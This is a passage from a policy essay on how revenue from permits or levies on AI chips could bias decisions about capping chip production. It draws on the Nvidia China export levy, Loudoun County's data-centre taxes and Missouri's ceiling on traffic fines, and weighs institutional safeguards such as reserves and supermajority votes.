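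The government may have collected more than this, because Nvidia owes the tariff when a chip enters the United States, even if nobody in China receives it. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The $2.4 billion cannot include most of them, because that would be only $4,000 a chip. If all 600,000 had come through the United States and Nvidia had paid the tariff on $31,000 each, the 2025 price of the older H100, the government would have received about $4.7 billion.

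### The charge and the defence

Politicians from both parties objected as soon as Trump confirmed the 15 percent share. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses" (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). His Democratic counterpart, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said, "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." Derek Scissors, of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, compared risking security for tax revenue to cutting the defence budget. They feared an incentive like the one the levy creates in the worked example, since the government earns more with every chip it approves.

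The administration mostly defended the sales and said less about the payment. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Lutnick also wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that Chinese technology would otherwise become the standard in other countries. Kessler defended the H200 sales on similar grounds and said controls should change as technology does.

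These are serious arguments, particularly because export controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building powerful AI models. But they would justify selling the chips without any payment. Nvidia should not have had to pay for permission to sell the H20 if it was too old to be dangerous, and the payment did not reduce any danger it did pose. Bessent seemed to find the payment attractive in itself. "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" he asked in August 2025.

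A charge can shrink a harmful trade by raising prices, as cigarette taxes do. But Nvidia reports that it could not pass any of the cost of the H200 tariff on to its customers. The money came out of Nvidia's profits, so the tariff gave Chinese companies no reason to buy fewer chips.

### Did the money change the decision?

The order of events is evidence against the simplest charge, that Washington allowed H20 sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. It agreed to the sales in July, apparently in return for rare earths, and the 15 percent share followed in August. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst quoted by Gordon, saw the payment as an add-on. But Washington didn't issue the licences until August, so the money may have helped to secure them. For the H200, according to Meeks, Trump was negotiating over the government's share before Nvidia had any licence.

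The number of chips approved is better evidence that revenue did not control the decision. In the applications that the Commerce Department approved, Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips, but the department allowed only about a quarter of that number. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the tariff on the rest would have come to about $19 billion. Officials who mainly wanted money would probably not have cut the requests so much, though they gave up far less than $19 billion if they expected Beijing to block most of the imports anyway. The government also kept its ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

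Critics can point out that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. This suggests that the security review was lenient, but it doesn't show that money was the reason. Huang had lobbied for the sales for months, and Trump wanted a trade agreement with China. Meeks also says that Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom about a month before the H200 deal, though he has offered no evidence that the gift was a condition of the deal.

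In November 2026 the administration blocked Chinese companies from remotely using Nvidia's latest chips in data centres outside China. Days later, Bessent said that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. The government was stricter with remote use, which probably earned it no tariff revenue, than with sales, much as American states were stricter with tobacco companies outside the settlement. But the chips used remotely were also more powerful, which is reason enough to treat them differently.

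The United States did not depend on the money, and no federal programme had to close when Nvidia stopped shipping. The federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, so $600 million is roughly 0.05 percent of a quarter's receipts. Even $4.7 billion would be less than 0.1 percent of a year's receipts.

Ordinary taxes give the US government a much larger stake in the chip industry than the tariff on chip sales to China does. Nvidia recorded an income tax expense of $11.8 billion for the quarter to July 2026, about 20 times the estimated tariff on its China sales in the following quarter. Some of that tax goes to other countries, but the US Treasury would benefit from most of Nvidia's success even without a special charge on exports.

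The H200 arrangement is the closest existing example of a chip cap with a levy, since the US government both capped sales and collected a tariff on them. But China kept sales far below the number the US had approved, so the US cap probably never limited them. The case therefore can't show how officials would choose between a lower cap and a budget that relied on the tariff. It does suggest that a government may try to charge for permission even when it has little need for the money and faces legal obstacles.

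### A county that needs its data centres

Loudoun County, near Washington, D.C., has more than 250 data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that they provide almost 40 percent of the county's tax revenue. The county has spent the money on schools and roads, and has cut property taxes by about 30 percent over the past decade. If the data-centre revenue disappeared, the county would have to raise its other taxes by nearly two thirds to collect the same total, or else cut spending.

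The tax has an awkward feature. Data centres lose value as they age and so pay less, which is why Marketplace concludes that Loudoun has needed to keep approving new ones. An invented example shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a new data centre pays $100 million in its first year and $20 million less in each later year, until it pays nothing. A county that allows one new centre a year eventually collects $300 million annually. If it then stops approving them, its revenue falls to $200 million the next year and $120 million the year after, even though every existing centre is still open. (Operators that replaced their old equipment would slow the decline.)

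In a halt, this problem would be worse for a fund that sold permits for new chips, because it could not keep taxing older ones.

Loudoun has tried to prepare for lower revenue. A few years ago it created a Revenue Stabilization Fund, which will get most of its money from data-centre taxes. Robert Wertz, the county's chief tax assessor, says the fund is meant to cover "blips" caused by mistaken estimates. It can give officials time to adjust, but it can't permanently replace 40 percent of the county's tax revenue. Singapore's colonial government had a more ambitious aim when it saved part of its revenue to replace its income from opium.

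The county has also made new data centres harder to build. Residents object to living beside them and to their use of power and water. In March 2025 the county's elected board ended a rule that had let developers build data centres in some areas without the board's approval. Loudoun thus tightened its rules despite its heavy dependence on data centre revenue. But the board can still approve new data centres, and projects that already had permission could go on adding to revenue for years. The board will face a harder choice when refusing a new site means raising taxes soon afterwards.

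Some residents would pay higher taxes to stop the data centres. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher, told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax. Others would not, and industry supporters answer the backlash by pointing to the local tax revenue (Sowers, 2026, *Taxing the data centers*).

Loudoun's experience doesn't prove that revenue caused the county to approve more data centres than it should have. The industry began to grow there in the 1990s, along an early network of fibre-optic cables, and the county came to rely on the taxes because it already had so many data centres. A convincing test would compare the county's decisions when revenue was falling with its decisions when revenue was rising, as researchers did with traffic tickets in North Carolina.

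The Loudoun residents who live with the data centres also benefit from the lower taxes and vote for the county board, so the board has a political reason to weigh the harm against the money. Most people at risk from AI chips would have no vote over a chip authority, so an authority that depended on permits for 40 percent of its budget could be slower to tighten its limits than Loudoun has been.

Virginia has taxed the electricity that data centres use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour since July 2026, but it may keep no more than $600 million a year and must refund the rest, according to National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). The state therefore gains nothing more from this tax once data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. But it also exempts much of their equipment from sales tax if the companies invest and create jobs. Virginia is giving up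 this revenue to attract data centres, so the cap on the electricity tax does not remove its interest in having more of them.

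## Which rules could keep the money out of the decision?

Virginia's limit on what it may keep from its electricity tax is an example of an insulating rule. It works for that tax but doesn't affect the state's other interests in data centres. Most rules that a chip agreement might adopt have a similar gap.

In the worked example, permits raise $240 billion a year at the safety-based cap of 4 million chips and $320 billion at the revenue-maximising cap of 8 million. Good rules would keep both the $80 billion a year gained by loosening the cap and the $240 billion a year lost in a halt from influencing the decision. They would also have to work once the danger had passed and the permits ought to become worthless.

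### Separating the decision from the money

One council could set the cap and be funded by assessed contributions from member states, while a separate fund sold the permits and spent the proceeds. The council's staff would then earn the same whether the council set the cap at 4 million chips, set it at 8 million or called a halt, so they would have no financial reason to choose a cap other than the safe one.

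Splitting the authority in two, so that the delegates who vote on the cap don't handle the money, achieves little if both halves answer to the same finance ministers. Suppose ten states share the revenue equally and each has a vote on the council. If each state receives $24 billion at a cap of 4 million chips and $32 billion at 8 million, loosening the cap is worth $8 billion to every state. Sweden's towns had much the same problem with the Gothenburg spirits companies until the surplus went to the national government.

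Sending the money to something the decision-makers do not have to fund would help more. *Dismantling Policing for Profit* (Rubinstein, 2021) proposes this for Missouri, where many towns get part of their revenue from fines that their own police and courts impose. In 2014 the mayor of Edmundson, a town of about 800 people, told its 11 police officers in writing that their tickets would "directly affect pay adjustments". Under the proposal, towns would have to hand their fines to a state education fund, as a working group of Missouri's supreme court had recommended in 2016. But North Carolina already gives its fines to schools, and tickets there still rose after local revenue fell, perhaps because counties pay some of the schools' costs.

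A chip agreement could go further and pay the rents only to countries with no vote on the cap. Voting countries would then lose their $8 billion, which is one of their reasons for joining.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is a more encouraging example of separation. It earns interest on the bonds it holds, covers its own costs and gives the rest to the Treasury, which received more than $100 billion for 2021. When the Fed raised interest rates from March 2022 to fight inflation, it had to pay commercial banks more on their deposits than its bonds earned, and its payments to the Treasury almost stopped. It kept raising rates until July 2023 anyway. A chip council would find this harder because, unlike the Fed, it could not create money to pay its bills. The Fed also still comes under political pressure, as in 2025, when President Trump pressed it to cut rates, partly to reduce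 the interest the government pays on its debt.

### Keeping a fixed sum and giving away the rest

An authority could instead keep a fixed budget and return the surplus. If the authority costs $2 billion a year to run, permit sales would cover that at any cap from about 25,000 chips a year to almost 16 million. Its staff would gain nothing from a looser cap within that range, but they would still lose their income in a halt or when the cap ended. Someone would also have to set the budget, and the FDA's experience suggests that whoever renews it can ask for something in return.

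Whoever receives the other $238 billion will also have a financial stake in the cap. Shared equally among 8 billion people, the money comes to about $30 each at the safe cap of 4 million and $40 at the looser cap of 8 million. Few people in rich countries would campaign for another $10. If only the 340 million people of the United States shared it, each would get about $700 at the safe cap and $935 at the looser one, and a politician could win votes by promising the extra $235.

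A dividend can create voters who will defend it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil savings since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it roughly in half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full amount.

A chip fund could also borrow an idea from Alaska's formula, which bases the dividend on several years of investment earnings, so one bad year for oil hardly changes the payment. The fund could pay out each year's rent in five equal yearly instalments. If the limit rose from 4 million chips to 8 million, the total dividend would then rise by only $16 billion in the first year instead of $80 billion, which should make loosening the limit less attractive to a government facing an election. In a halt, payments would fall from $240 billion to $192 billion in the first year and $144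 billion in the second, and would end in the fifth. Households would still lose the money, but they would have time to adjust.

### Missouri's ceiling on fines

Capping the share of a budget that can come from chip rents would target fiscal dependence directly. Missouri has capped traffic fines this way since 1995, when its legislature acted against Macks Creek, a town of about 270 people that got roughly three quarters of its revenue from tickets. The cap began at 45 percent of a town's revenue and fell to 35 percent in 2009 and 30 percent in 2013, according to Justia's *City of Normandy v. Greitens*. After the unrest in Ferguson, the legislature lowered it to 20 percent from January 2016. Towns must send anything above the cap to the state, according to the Missouri Department of Revenue's *Excess Traffic Fines*.

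Missouri's municipal courts collected $109.7 million in fines in 2014, $78.7 million in 2016 and $48.4 million in 2020, according to Rubinstein, although the pandemic may have reduced the 2020 figure. The ceiling probably caused only part of this decline. The Associated Press (2015) reported that municipal court collections in St. Louis County had already dropped by 38 percent in the first seven months of 2015, before the new limit took effect. Some towns may have been preparing for the limit, but it directly affected few of them, since only seven of the 146 towns that answered a survey for fiscal year 2014 got more than 20 percent of their budgets from their courts.

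The towns were also under legal pressure. The federal government investigated Ferguson, and the legal group ArchCity Defenders filed 52 lawsuits over ten years against practices in 20 municipalities. According to KSDK's *Report from ArchCity Defenders shows impact from sweeping municipal court reforms*, court revenue in the town of St. Ann fell by 95.4 percent between 2014 and 2023. St. Ann had been getting almost 40 percent of its general revenue from fines and fees. If its other income had stayed the same, cutting fines and fees by a little over 60 percent would have met the 20 percent limit, so something other than the limit seems to have caused the rest of the fall.

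The ceiling's main weakness is that a town below it keeps every extra dollar. In the same survey, the number of towns above 20 percent fell from seven to two by fiscal year 2016, while the number between 10 and 20 percent rose from six to nine. These numbers are very small, and more towns answered in the later year, but they are consistent with some towns cutting their fines just enough to comply.

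Towns also escaped the early law, which covered only some traffic offences, by reclassifying tickets and fining people for other things. Pagedale, a city of about 3,000 people, increased its non-traffic tickets by 495 percent after 2010, according to the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the city on behalf of its residents. The Institute for Justice (2018) reports that Pagedale cited 39 percent of its adults for housing violations, many of them trivial. The version of the law in force since August 2016 counts breaches of local ordinances as well as minor traffic offences (Justia, *Political subdivisions to annually calculate percentage of revenue from municipal ordinance violations*). Pagedale's fine revenue then fell from about $215,000 in 2018 to $56,666 in 2024 (Institute for Justice, *Federal Court Ends Historic Consent Decree That Stopped Pagedale’s Policing-for-Profit Scheme*,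 2026). A federal court was supervising the city throughout those years, so the wider ceiling can't account for all of that fall either.

Enforcement was weak for a long time. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch found in 2009 that the state had never distributed excess fines under the law. The Missouri State Auditor (2017) complained that audits had too often found "blatant disregard" for the reporting rules. Six towns were apparently still above 20 percent in 2018, according to data Rubinstein cites.

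The towns also went to court. The legislature had set a stricter limit of 12.5 percent for St. Louis County, and Normandy and 11 other cities persuaded the courts to strike it down because it singled out one county. In *City of Normandy v. Kehoe* (2025), the Supreme Court of Missouri refused to let the state revive it. Reason's *Missouri Town Dissolves Its Police Force* describes how St. Ann laid off ten officers as the stricter limit approached, and how Charlack decided to close its police department. A ceiling is much easier to introduce before anyone has hired staff with the money.

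*Reinforcing the Web of Municipal Courts* (2022) notes that there is little direct evidence about how the reforms changed how courts behave. Missouri's record suggests that a ceiling can help restrain the most dependent governments, provided it covers every similar source of income and someone checks the accounts.

### What a ceiling would do to a chip cap

Suppose the ten states that share the permit revenue each have a budget of $200 billion, and the agreement lets permits supply at most 10 percent of it. Each state could then keep at most $20 billion. At a cap of 4 million chips, each state's share would have been $24 billion, so the ceiling already applies, and raising the cap to 8 million would not increase what any state keeps. A ceiling of 20 percent would have no effect, because it would allow each state $40 billion and no state's share exceeds $32 billion at any cap.

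Even the stricter ceiling stops working if the safe cap falls. At 2 million chips, each state's share is $14 billion. Raising the cap to 3.1 million would increase that share to the full $20 billion, so the states would have a reason to resist the last and perhaps most urgent part of the tightening. A halt would still cost each state a tenth of its budget.

The money above the ceiling also has to go somewhere. At the safe cap, it comes to $40 billion a year, which could go into savings.

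### Saving enough to stop

A fund that collects $240 billion a year and spends $100 billion saves $140 billion. To keep up its spending through a three-year halt it needs $300 billion, which takes just over two years to save. If it spends $200 billion a year, it needs $600 billion but saves only $40 billion, so it takes 15 years. A fund that spends everything never gets there. (These figures ignore interest.)

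Once the reserve is full, officials may see little reason to keep saving. But if they spend the other $140 billion as well, yearly spending rises to $240 billion and the reserve lasts only 15 months. The rule should therefore set the size of the reserve in years of spending rather than as a fixed sum.

A reserve protects recipients from sudden cuts, the threat that led American states to side with Philip Morris over its appeal bond, but it only delays the loss. As the third year of a halt ended, officials would face the same cuts a fund without savings would have faced at the start, and would have the same reason to declare the halt over. If the halt was meant to last until researchers had solved some problem, nobody could say how large a reserve would be enough.

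Norway's government puts its petroleum income into a fund and aims to spend only the expected return, currently about 3 percent a year. At that rate, a chip fund would need $3.3 trillion to spend $100 billion a year indefinitely. Saving that much would take about 14 years of permit sales at the safe cap, with nothing spent in the meantime. The spending could then continue even if a permanent halt ended permit sales. But a government that no longer depends on the revenue can still want more of it. Norway still licenses new oil and gas exploration, partly to protect jobs.

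Large savings also attract governments that are short of money. The European Union paid for much of its €20 billion energy plan with allowances from a fund that few people yet relied on. A chip reserve held for a halt that might never come would be just as tempting.

### Borrowing against the rents, or selling them

Borrowing would weaken the reserve. If the fund had borrowed against future permit sales and owed lenders $60 billion a year, it would need $160 billion a year during a halt instead of $100 billion. Savings of $300 billion would then run out in less than two years. A ban on borrowing would prevent this, but the fund would still gain $80 billion from selling new permits if the cap were loosened.

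The ban would also have to cover early sales. If a fund sold 2035 permits in 2030, it would be spending income from later years, and the buyers would expect refunds if a halt made the permits worthless. Most of the extra European allowances came from future auctions in this way.

Selling the future income outright, as Haile recommends for tobacco payments, moves the risk to investors. Alaska, however, still defended Philip Morris after selling most of its share of those payments. An authority that had sold all its permit income would lose no money by choosing 4 million chips over 8 million, or by halting production. Investors would know this and pay very little for income that the seller could abolish for free. They would pay more if the contract promised them compensation.

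Chicago made such a promise in 2008, when it sold 75 years of income from its parking meters for about $1.15 billion and agreed to compensate the buyer when it took spaces out of use. A similar contract would oblige a chip authority to pay investors $80 billion a year if it cut the cap from 8 million chips to 4 million, exactly what it would have lost if it had kept the income. Without such a clause, the sale would protect the authority from that loss but raise much less money, and the new owners would have a strong reason to lobby for a cap of 8 million. A ban on both borrowing and selling is probably safer.

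### A higher bar for loosening

The council could require a simple majority to tighten the cap and three quarters of the votes to loosen it. With ten members, any three could then block a move from 4 million chips to 8 million, even if the other seven wanted another $8 billion each. This would make it harder for members to act on their financial incentives, though it wouldn't remove them. It would fail if eight members depended on the money, because they would have enough votes to loosen the cap.

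It also does nothing about a cap that is too tight. If the safe cap were 12 million chips, but the members would earn the most with a cap of 8 million, three of them could keep it there. If the danger passed, the same three could preserve that cap, wasting $160 billion a year. A high bar might even discourage tightening. Officials who were unsure whether the safe cap was 3 million or 6 million would be more willing to try 3 million if they could easily reverse the decision.

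The cap could expire every few years unless a majority renewed it, but then half the council could end a cap that was still needed by refusing to vote for it. Alternatively, if an independent panel found that the danger had passed, the cap could end unless three quarters of the council voted to keep it. The International Seabed Authority approves mining plans in much the same way. This rule would give the panel a lot of power, so its funding and appointments would need as much protection as the council's.

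### When earmarking makes things worse

Haile's case for earmarking tobacco revenue holds only if the need for the money falls along with cigarette sales. For some obvious uses of chip rents, the need would rise as chip sales fell.

Suppose the agreement sets aside revenue from permits to compensate chipmakers for idle factories, at $10,000 for each chip the cap prevents them from making. Without a cap they would make 16 million chips a year, so they would be owed nothing if the cap were set at that level and $160 billion a year if production halted.

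| Cap (millions of chips) | Compensation owed | Auction revenue | Revenue from a $20,000 levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 240 | 240 |
| 8 | 80 | 320 | 160 |
| 4 | 120 | 240 | 80 |
| 2 | 140 | 140 | 40 |
| 0 (halt) | 160 | 0 | 0 |

*Invented example. Billions of dollars a year.*

The compensation bill is largest at a cap of zero, when the fund has no income to pay it. Under an auction, the fund can't meet its obligations at any cap below 2 million chips. Under the levy, it can't meet them below 5.3 million, so it could not afford the safe cap of 4 million. Compensation also raises the cap that leaves an auction-funded authority with the most to spend, from 8 million chips to 9 million, because each extra chip allowed saves $10,000 in compensation.

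Safety research has a milder version of this problem, because governments would probably want more of it when the danger was greatest and the cap was tightest. Help for workers who lose their jobs to AI fits Haile's condition better, since fewer chips should mean less automation. But existing chips would keep running for years after a halt, so the need for help would fall more slowly than the income.

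Earmarked money can also replace ordinary funding instead of adding to it, as when American counties cut police budgets after large seizures. Many American states reserve their lottery profits for schools. William Evans and Ping Zhang estimated in 2007 that each dollar of this money raised school spending by more than 50 cents but clearly less than a dollar, which suggests that legislatures moved some of their usual school funding elsewhere.

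Suppose governments spend $6 billion a year on AI safety research, and the agreement adds $10 billion from permits. If governments gradually cut their own contribution to $1 billion, researchers gain only $5 billion. If a halt then ended the permit revenue and there were no reserve, their funding would drop to $1 billion, well below the original $6 billion. The agreement could require governments to maintain their own spending, but it would be hard to prove what they would have spent otherwise.

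### Giving the permits away

Governments could avoid handling the money by giving permits to chipmakers for free. Chipmakers would then gain an extra $80 billion if the cap rose from 4 million chips to 8 million, and they employ many lobbyists and know more about chips than their regulators do. Governments would still have a financial reason to loosen the cap, because a 25 percent tax on the chipmakers' scarcity rent would bring in $60 billion at 4 million chips and $80 billion at 8 million.

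Europe's carbon market similarly gave power companies most of their allowances free until 2013. Many companies raised electricity prices as if they had paid for the allowances, so their shareholders gained at customers' expense.

Companies that own valuable permits may also fight to keep a cap that is no longer needed. New York City capped the number of taxis in 1937 and did not issue more permits until 1996. By then each permit was worth well over $100,000, and the owners had strong reasons to oppose competition. Chipmakers with free permits would lose all their scarcity rent when the cap ended, so they might become its most determined defenders.

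### Ways around the rules

Officials who lose one source of income often look for another. Many American states have tried to weaken the profit motive in policing by sending the proceeds of seized property to schools or the general budget. But since 1984, police have been able to hand the property to a federal agency, which takes ownership under federal law and returns up to 80 percent of the proceeds to them. The criminologists Jefferson Holcomb, Tomislav Kovandzic and Marian Williams found in 2011 that police received more through this federal programme where state law made forfeiture harder or less profitable for them.

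New Mexico tried to close the gap in 2015 by abolishing civil forfeiture and barring police from handing property worth less than $50,000 to federal agencies. Albuquerque, its largest city, still seized cars under a local ordinance until 2018.

A government that could not keep permit revenue could still raise money from chips in other ways. It could tax data centres or put a tariff on chips, as Washington did when a direct share of Nvidia's revenue was hard to defend legally. It could also buy shares in chipmakers, as the United States did in August 2025 when it took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. To leave no gaps, a rule would have to cover every payment that rises with the number of chips, including ordinary profits tax, and few governments would accept that.

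Voting rules can be evaded too. California requires a two-thirds vote of its legislature to raise taxes, but lawmakers could once raise money by a simple majority if they called the charge a fee. Voters tightened the definition of a fee in 2010. A chip council that needed a three-quarters vote to raise the cap might find it easier to exempt replacement chips or narrow the definition of an AI chip. The agreement should require the same vote for exemptions and changes to definitions.

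### One combination and its weakest point

The following rules would cover most of these gaps in the worked example. Assessed contributions, agreed for five years at a time, pay for the council, its inspectors and an independent panel. A separate fund auctions one-year permits, and it may not borrow, sell permits early or sell its future income. The fund first saves $300 billion, which takes 15 months at the safe cap. It then pays member states a total of $100 billion a year in proportion to their populations, whatever the cap is, and saves the rest. The council can tighten the cap by a simple majority but needs three quarters to loosen it. However, if the panel finds that the danger has passed, the cap ends unless three quarters of the council vote to keep it.

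Permits raise at least $100 billion at any cap between about 1.4 million and 14.6 million chips. Within that range, changing the cap would not change what any state received. A three-year halt would not interrupt the payments either. The states would still have a reason to stay in the agreement, but they would also have some reason to resist a very long halt or the end of the cap, though the savings would soften the loss of income in either case.

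The weakest point is the $100 billion limit on payments. After ten years at the safe cap, the fund would hold about $1.5 trillion, and the governments that wrote the limit would have to explain to voters why they could not spend it. If they raised the payments to $240 billion, the fund would pay out everything it earned at 4 million chips, and any further tightening of the cap would start to use up its savings. The change could still look harmless because it would not require making any more chips. Requiring a unanimous vote to change the limit might not help much, because every member would gain from a higher payment.
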